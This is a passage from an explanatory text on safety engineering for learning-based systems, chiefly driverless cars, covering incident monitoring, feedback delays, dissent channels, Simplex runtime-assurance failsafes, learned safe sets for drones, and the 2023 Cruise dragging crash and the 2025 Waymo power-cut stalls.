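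The monitoring has to record how often the situation arose as well as how often the system failed. Ten failures at construction zones are alarming if the cars met 50 such zones, but much less so if they met 50,000. Engineers also need enough sensor data to work out what happened. Song and colleagues heard that complete logs can be hard to obtain. Staff sometimes have to transfer them by hand, and laws on moving data between countries may require local data centres and the removal of personal details.

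Under-reporting has the same effect as a sensor that reads too low. If a company keeps improving its software until it receives one report per million miles, and people report only a quarter of the failures, the real rate will be four failures per million miles. A drop in reporting can look like an improvement in safety. Reports may also omit the most important facts. In 2024 the driverless taxi company Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty because its reports to NHTSA about a crash did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

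Missing reports also slow the feedback loop. Suppose a fleet averages two incidents of one kind a week, and an update doubles this to four. Weekly counts vary by chance, so the company investigates only when there are six or more, which would happen about once in 60 weeks if the average stayed at two. After the update, the chance of reaching six in a given week is about 21%, so the company would wait 4.7 weeks on average. If people report only half the incidents, the company receives an average of one report a week before the update and two after it. With a threshold of four reports, which gives a similar rate of false alarms, the average wait rises to seven weeks.

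The fleet keeps driving while engineers find the cause, write a correction and test it. A fault that causes four incidents a week will cause 48 over a 12-week delay, or 96 if the fleet is twice as large. A company can reduce the number of incidents by restricting the cars first and correcting the software later, as Waymo did for flood-prone roads.

Delay can also make people overcorrect. Suppose a hospital continually adjusts the alert threshold of its sepsis model to reach a target rate of missed cases, but needs six weeks to confirm who had sepsis. If a change of one unit in the threshold changes the rate by one unit, the earlier limit applies with d = 6 weeks:

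K < π / (2 × 6) ≈ 0.26 per week

The hospital should therefore correct well under a quarter of the measured error each week. Larger corrections to the threshold may make the number of alerts swing between too many and too few, even though the model and the patients have not changed.

An update can introduce new errors because it rarely changes only the behaviour it was meant to change. If a new version reduces the error rate from 5% to 4% of test cases, it may have corrected 1% and left the rest alone, or corrected 3% and broken another 2%. Retraining a neural network makes the second outcome more likely, since even a different random seed changed how the image-recognition networks described earlier handled unusual pictures. Changing one component can also disrupt another, as when Waymo's new prediction software made an older feature for giving way misjudge school buses.

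Regression tests catch known failures when they recur. Finding new failures requires other tests or further use. An engineer told Song and colleagues that his company releases software in stages, with a mileage target for each. Suppose a company's fleet drives 2 million miles a week, and the company first sends an update to 5% of the cars. The updated cars drive 100,000 miles in the first week, enough to reveal a fault that occurs every 10,000 miles. They would take about two years to encounter a fault that occurs every 10 million miles.

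Frequent updates also reduce the evidence about each version. If the whole fleet drives 2 million miles without a particular type of failure before the next update, the 95% upper confidence bound on that version's rate of such failures is about 1.5 per million miles. Time and budgets limit how much teams retest, and Song and colleagues report that teams may have to accept known limitations.

### Feedback from affected people

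All these loops take the target as given. Dobbe and colleagues use "feedback" more broadly, to include objections to the target itself. They draw on cybernetics, the study of how systems respond to feedback, and on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who describes dissent as the form of feedback particular to democracies. They define dissent as deliberate feedback that is unlike the system's previous inputs and challenges the agreement on which the specification rests.

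In the eye-screening trial in Thailand, engineers could have counted the rejected photographs and adjusted the camera settings to reduce their number. But the nurses who found some of those photographs clear enough were questioning the quality standard itself, and measuring how well the clinics met that standard could not have shown whether it was right.

Dobbe and colleagues contrast dissent with preference learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour. They argue that preference learning is inadequate when behaviour is hard to observe, or when observing it would require surveillance or invite manipulation. Preference learning can also misinterpret the behaviour of people who have no good alternative. If pedestrians stop crossing a street because driverless taxis frighten them, a system that observes only the street may record fewer conflicts.

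Dobbe and colleagues use exit and voice to judge whether people have real influence. Exit means people can stop using the system without risk and have an alternative. Voice means they can propose changes, and developers regularly consider and test the proposals and keep them informed. A passenger can choose another taxi, but pedestrians and road workers cannot leave the streets where the taxis drive, so voice matters more for them, whether through the company, a city council or a regulator.

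Such channels have the weaknesses of any measurement. The people with the most time or the best connections may complain most, while those at greatest risk may not know whom to contact. Groups may also want incompatible things, as when passengers prefer faster cars and residents prefer slower ones. Dobbe and colleagues expect such conflicts and want people to settle them by deliberation rather than by formula, because they see no common scale for weighing every value. Where agreement is impossible, they want to keep the option of not building the system.

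The framework is conceptual and includes no trial in which complaint channels reduced accidents. A company could also collect objections and ignore them. But unlike an accident count, a complaint can reveal a wrong target before anyone is hurt, and people outside the company may be the first to notice that its engineers are measuring the wrong thing.

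## Failsafe design

A feedback loop corrects errors after they occur, which is too late if a single error can kill someone. Dobbe and colleagues therefore list failsafe procedures alongside feedback control. A failsafe puts a system into a safe state when the system fails or operates outside the conditions its designers planned for. This requires a way to detect the problem, a safe state the system can reach, and enough time to reach it.

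Lift brakes have used a failsafe design since the 1850s. The tension in the rope holds a spring-loaded catch open. If the rope breaks, the spring pushes the catch into the guide rails and the cabin stops within a short distance. The loss of tension triggers the brake, which needs no power, software or information about why the rope broke.

Emergency braking in a car depends on more assumptions. A car at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, needs a distance of

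vt + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a half-second delay before braking covers 7.5 m during the delay and 18.75 m while braking, so it stops in 26.25 m on a dry road where it can brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road where it can brake at only 3 m/s², it stops in 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 m.

Suppose the developers assume a dry road and make the failsafe brake when an obstacle is 26.25 m ahead. On the wet road, the car travels 7.5 m before the brakes act and has 18.75 m left. It reaches the obstacle at

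√(15² − 2 × 3 × 18.75) ≈ 10.6 m/s

or about 38 km/h, with half of its original kinetic energy. The detector and the brakes both worked, but the designers had set the switch for the wrong road.

Designers could make the car brake 45 m from an obstacle in all weather, but it would then often brake needlessly on dry roads. To stop safely on slippery roads, the car could instead always drive more slowly, or measure the friction and adjust.

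### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed a general design for this kind of switch in the 1990s, called the Simplex architecture. It has three parts:

- A complex controller normally runs the machine. It may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify.
- A safety controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly or prove correct.
- A decision module monitors the machine and chooses which controller's commands to carry out.

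The decision module has to switch to the safety controller while the machine is still in a recoverable state, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as one from which the safety controller can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. A car moving at 15 m/s towards an obstacle 20 m away has not hit it yet, but is no longer in a recoverable state.

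The module also needs a margin, because the machine moves between checks. If the module checks ten times a second, a car at 15 m/s gets up to 1.5 m closer before the next one. So on the dry road, the module should switch at 27.75 m instead of 26.25 m.

Engineers have used Simplex in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics, according to *S3A* (2012), a paper on protecting such systems from malware. They can also update the complex controller while the old safety controller stays ready to take over. This is useful for learned policies, whose behaviour can change unpredictably with each update.

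The design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a crash in the operating system could disable the safety controller or the decision module as well. Some versions therefore run these two parts on a separate chip. A fault in a shared sensor can also defeat the design. If both controllers rely on one camera and it misses a pedestrian, nothing prompts the decision module to switch to the safety controller.

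Proving a safety controller correct can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. Before the machine carries out a new command, a decision module checks that a safe plan would still be available afterwards. If not, the machine follows the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues proved that the method is safe and used it to prevent collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft, although the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The checks still need a correct prediction of how each aircraft will move.

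Setting the switch between controllers remains a compromise. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) identifies the two main difficulties as balancing safety against performance and avoiding abrupt changes when one controller takes over from the other. It proposes blending the two controllers' commands, with weights that change gradually.

### A safe set that changes with experience

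In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues calculate where to switch and use measurements to revise the result. Dobbe and colleagues cite the method as a way to prevent disasters in systems that learn while in use.

The method starts from an approximate model of the machine:

rate of change of x = f(x, u, d(x))

Here x is the machine's state, such as its height and speed, and u is the command. The disturbance d(x) stands for everything the model leaves out. Nobody knows its value, so the designers assume it lies within some bound.

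The computer then treats safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance. It calculates V(x), the smallest margin from a forbidden state that the machine will ever have if the controller gives the best possible commands and the disturbance takes the worst values within the bound. The safe set is all states where V(x) is zero or more. While V(x) is positive, the learning policy may give any command. At the boundary, the safety controller overrides it with the safest command available, which keeps the machine in the set because it cannot leave without crossing the boundary.

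Suppose a drone is falling at 2 m/s, and the model predicts that full thrust will slow it by 5 m/s². If the disturbance could be up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction, the drone can count on only 3.5 m/s². It must apply full thrust at a height of

2² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 0.57 m

If an unexpected downward force takes away 3 m/s² instead, the drone slows at only 2 m/s² and hits the ground at about 1.3 m/s. Setting a car's switch for a dry road is the same mistake.

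Fisac and colleagues therefore have the drone compare its measured acceleration with the model's prediction. A statistical method called a Gaussian process uses the differences to estimate the disturbance in each state, with a mean m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The new bound is the 95% range, m(x) ± 1.96σ(x). More data usually narrow this range and enlarge the safe set, so the learning policy gets more freedom.

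Recalculating the safe set takes time, so between updates the computer keeps estimating the probability that the disturbance in the current state lies within the bound. If that probability falls below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over even if the system is still inside the safe set.

The team tested the method on real quadcopters learning to follow a changing target height. In the first test, the policy started with all its settings at zero, so the drone went into free fall. The safety controller applied full thrust near the ground and stopped the fall. For a while it had to intervene repeatedly, which slowed learning because the policy could not observe the results of its own commands. The drone managed to climb towards the target after about 40 seconds and was roughly following it after 60 seconds, without ever crashing.

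In the second test, the drone revised its safe set in flight. The set calculated from the first 10 seconds of data was too large. The drone then measured disturbances near the edge of the assumed range, and the safety controller kept it away from the ground. With 20 seconds of data, the computer produced a smaller set, and the drone resumed following the target.

In the third test, the team switched on a fan near the floor that blew at the drone. Without the check on the model, the drone repeatedly hit the ground. With the check, it detected the mismatch and stayed above the affected region.

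The experiment shows that a failsafe can respond to a disturbance its designers did not include, but the paper gives no failure rates over repeated flights. The drone was also an unusually easy case. A motion-capture system gave it its exact position, the model covered only height and vertical speed, and the dangers were the floor and the ceiling. A car in traffic would have to find the obstacles itself and predict how they will move. The calculations become much harder as the number of variables grows. The check used in flight gave only a local guarantee, because the stronger version required too much computation.

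### The minimal risk condition

The usual failsafe for an automated vehicle is to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. The standard definition comes from SAE J3016, a document by the engineering association SAE International that also defines the levels of driving automation. Under this definition, the stop is meant to reduce the risk of a crash. A vehicle that needs no human driver must be able to reach this condition by itself.

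*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the risk in a "minimal risk condition" need not be minimal, and that SAE J3016, which defines the term, is not presented as a safety standard. A car stopped in a tunnel or on a railway crossing could meet the definition and still be in great danger.

Other standards describe how the car should stop. ISO 23793-1, published in 2024, covers stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways and ask a driver to take over when necessary. If the driver does not respond, the car may start its emergency manoeuvre ten seconds after the request. It should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s² and must switch on its hazard lights. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 m during the ten seconds and another 160 m while braking, so its sensors, steering and brakes have to keep working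 for about 520 m after the request.

Engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps working after a fault. A pacemaker cannot protect its patient by switching off, so its backup must keep the heart beating. Aircraft cannot stop in the air either. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller rolls the aircraft and pulls it upwards.

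Duplicate parts can keep such a system running, but two steering computers with the same software fault may fail together, just as two simulators can share an error.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped and then made things worse by moving again. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal in San Francisco and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from two reports commissioned by Cruise, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

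| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car commands braking and steering |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over and drags her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
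| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

According to Exponent, the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It was travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s) at that moment, so to stop within 6.6 m it needed to slow at about 8.2² / (2 × 6.6) ≈ 5.1 m/s², plus a little more to allow for the delay in the brakes.

The car dragged her about 6 m, at up to 7.7 mph, and she survived with serious injuries. According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull out of traffic, when it should have stayed still. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent also found the car had failed to locate the woman and had miscalculated its own position.

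All three requirements for a failsafe mattered here. The detector registered a collision but did not identify its type. The intended safe state was a stop beside the kerb, but driving there was unsafe with a person under the car. The car moved again after a twentieth of a second, which left no time for help. Remote staff could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over by the time they connected.

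Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense, so a monitor that checked only for broken components would have detected nothing before the car moved. The dragging ended early because the trapped woman caused a wheel to slip, which the car treated as a fault in its movement. Otherwise the dragging might have continued for up to 30 m.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until it has located all nearby pedestrians, including any under the car. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require a car to stop after an accident and allow it to resume only once self-checks or a human operator have confirmed that it is in a safe operating state. Self-checks alone might not have prevented the dragging, since Cruise's software had interpreted the situation incorrectly.

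### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Many Waymo cars had the opposite problem during a power cut and stayed where they were. On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but a car could also request confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to proceed, and it then waited for an answer.

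The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But around 5 p.m. the requests began to arrive too fast for staff to answer promptly. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that not all the stops involved dark signals, and that some resulted from ordinary traffic.

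A simple model shows how such a backlog can arise. Suppose a company has N cars, each of which drives for T minutes between requests, and its staff can answer C requests a minute. If N/T is greater than C, a queue forms and grows until the average wait is

N/C − T

Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute from a fleet of 800 cars, and each car sends a request after every 40 minutes of driving. The fleet then sends 20 requests a minute, and cars hardly wait. If a power cut reduces the driving time between requests to 10 minutes, the staff can answer each car only once every 800/40 = 20 minutes on average. Each car drives for 10 of those minutes and waits for the other 10, so half the fleet is waiting at any time. With the same staff, a fleet of 200 cars would send 20 requests a minute during the power cut and have no lasting queue.

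These numbers are invented, but the model is consistent with Waymo's account. Waymo said that the confirmation requests, which it had introduced early in its deployment, worked during smaller outages but needed adjusting for its current scale.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. In its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's transport agency identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

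SFMTA recorded at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved immobilised cars, while Waymo knew of two. SFMTA's records were a by-product of emergency work, and it accepts that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Waymo has since introduced alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to tell its cars that a whole region has lost power. These changes would help in another power cut, but less so if the cars could not communicate at all. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that this outage also disrupted mobile networks. Cars that rely on remote help may therefore lose it during a power cut, when they need it most.

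### Safety as control of the whole system

In both cases, the car was only part of the problem. Dobbe and colleagues draw on Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers. They quote her and Joel Moses as saying "safety then becomes a control problem". In this view, accidents happen when nobody adequately enforces the limits on how a system may be designed, built and operated.

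Leveson's method of hazard analysis looks for four kinds of unsafe control. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, give a command at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too short a time. The controller can be a manager or regulator as well as software.

| Who had control | Cruise crash | San Francisco power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Car's software | Pulled over when it should have stayed still | Waited for confirmation in traffic |
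| Remote staff | Connected after the car had moved | Answered too slowly because of the backlog |
| Company managers | Kept the fleet running | Suspended service about an hour after requests surged |
| Public authorities | Were not clearly told about the dragging | Could not reach the company quickly |

Restricting a system's operating domain can help a failsafe work. A speed limit gives the failsafe more time, and a ban on driving in floods removes some of the situations it would have to handle. But a company can enforce such restrictions only if it knows when conditions have changed. In San Francisco, the signals, the traffic and the demand for remote help all changed at once, although the streets were the same as on any other day.

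Releasing a system in stages also limits harm. A self-driving car company may start with safety drivers, then remove them on a few streets, and later add passengers, cars and districts. California has separate permits for testing and deployment. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that a person in the car could have prevented it from dragging a pedestrian. But the 2018 Uber crash showed that safety drivers need supervision too.

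Small stages cannot reveal every problem of scale. In the queue example, no lasting backlog forms with fewer than 400 cars, so even a perfect record with 200 is little evidence of what happens with 800. Developers could find this limit by simulating the queue or holding an exercise in which many cars request help at once.

SFMTA wants the state to require operators to have emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, update them as the fleets grow, and hold exercises with the city's emergency services. It also wants data on where cars stop and for how long. Waymo argues in its filing that the power cut raised no safety issues that the commission needs to address in its current rulemaking. The company also opposes new 30-day attestations when an established operator expands its domain, arguing that the operator's vehicles already have experience on the road.

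Remote help needs similar planning. Staff need the right information and enough time to act on it, and they must know whom to alert. Koopman found no indication that Cruise's remote staff had called the emergency services, although the staff knew that the car had hit someone, and a bystander made the call. Cruise first classed the crash as minor, and its managers abandoned their written response plan because it required too much manual work.

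Such behaviour is partly a matter of safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine whether people report danger and act on it. More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company was talking to regulators and the press. Cruise played or tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, but its staff did not point out the dragging, according to the company's summary of the Quinn Emanuel findings. The chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event and kept the fleet on the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

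The evidence about Cruise's culture comes mainly from reports that the company paid for. Smith (2024) notes that GM was also a client of Quinn Emanuel, and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. One case is also not enough to estimate how much a better culture would reduce accidents. Dobbe and colleagues recommend promoting a better culture but give no method for measuring it.

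### The cost of needless stops

Frequent false alarms can make a failsafe dangerous. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, H the harm that stopping would prevent, and C the harm that a needless stop would cause. Stopping reduces the expected harm if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (H + C)

If stopping for a real danger prevents 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop causes, the car should stop whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 0.1%. Most stops near this threshold will be needless, but stopping is still worthwhile.

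The values of H and C depend on the circumstances. A needless stop may delay a trip by only a few seconds on an empty street, but it could lead to a death if the vehicle stops in front of an ambulance. Hard braking can also cause a rear-end collision. In August 2024 Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles because they might brake unexpectedly when a car or cyclist approached from behind, according to *Software may cause unexpected braking*, a copy of the federal recall record.

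Setting a threshold for each car separately also fails to account for the effects of many cars stopping together. According to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of Waymo's stopped cars were blocking others during the power cut, so staff might have had to clear them in a particular order.

Pressure to avoid needless stops may create other risks. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that San Francisco officials had documented dozens of cases of driverless cars blocking traffic before August 2023. Koopman suggests that criticism of such incidents could have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly after a collision. This is conjecture about the company's motives, but a rule that reduces obstruction in most cases could well have contributed to the dragging.

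### Whether a failsafe only moves the modelling problem

Critics can object that a failsafe needs a model too. The braking example relied on an assumption about friction, Fisac and colleagues' safe set relied on a bound on the disturbance, and Cruise's response to a collision relied on a classification of the impact. Designers who cannot foresee the conditions of use when they train a policy may not foresee them when they design its failsafe either.

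A failsafe usually needs less information than the policy it backs up. A driving policy has to predict the behaviour of many people to get through a city, but a failsafe that stops the car before a detected obstacle needs only an upper limit on the delay and a lower limit on the braking force. Engineers can measure both on a track and choose pessimistic values, though the car will then drive more slowly or make more needless stops. They can also test a simple controller much more thoroughly than a large neural network.

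This advantage is greatest when the safe action is the same in most situations and the system can easily tell when to take it. It is smaller when the failsafe has to interpret a complicated scene. Using a pessimistic value for friction would not have helped Cruise's car detect the person underneath it. Staying still would have been a better default there, but the same behaviour blocked an ambulance during the power cut.

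A failsafe can also be valuable without being reliable by itself. If a driving policy makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and an independent failsafe misses 1% of such errors, a dangerous error gets past both about once in 100,000 hours. If the failsafe instead misses half of the policy's errors because it fails to detect the same pedestrians, the rate is about once in 2,000 hours. A failsafe with separate sensors and different assumptions is therefore more useful than a second copy of the policy.
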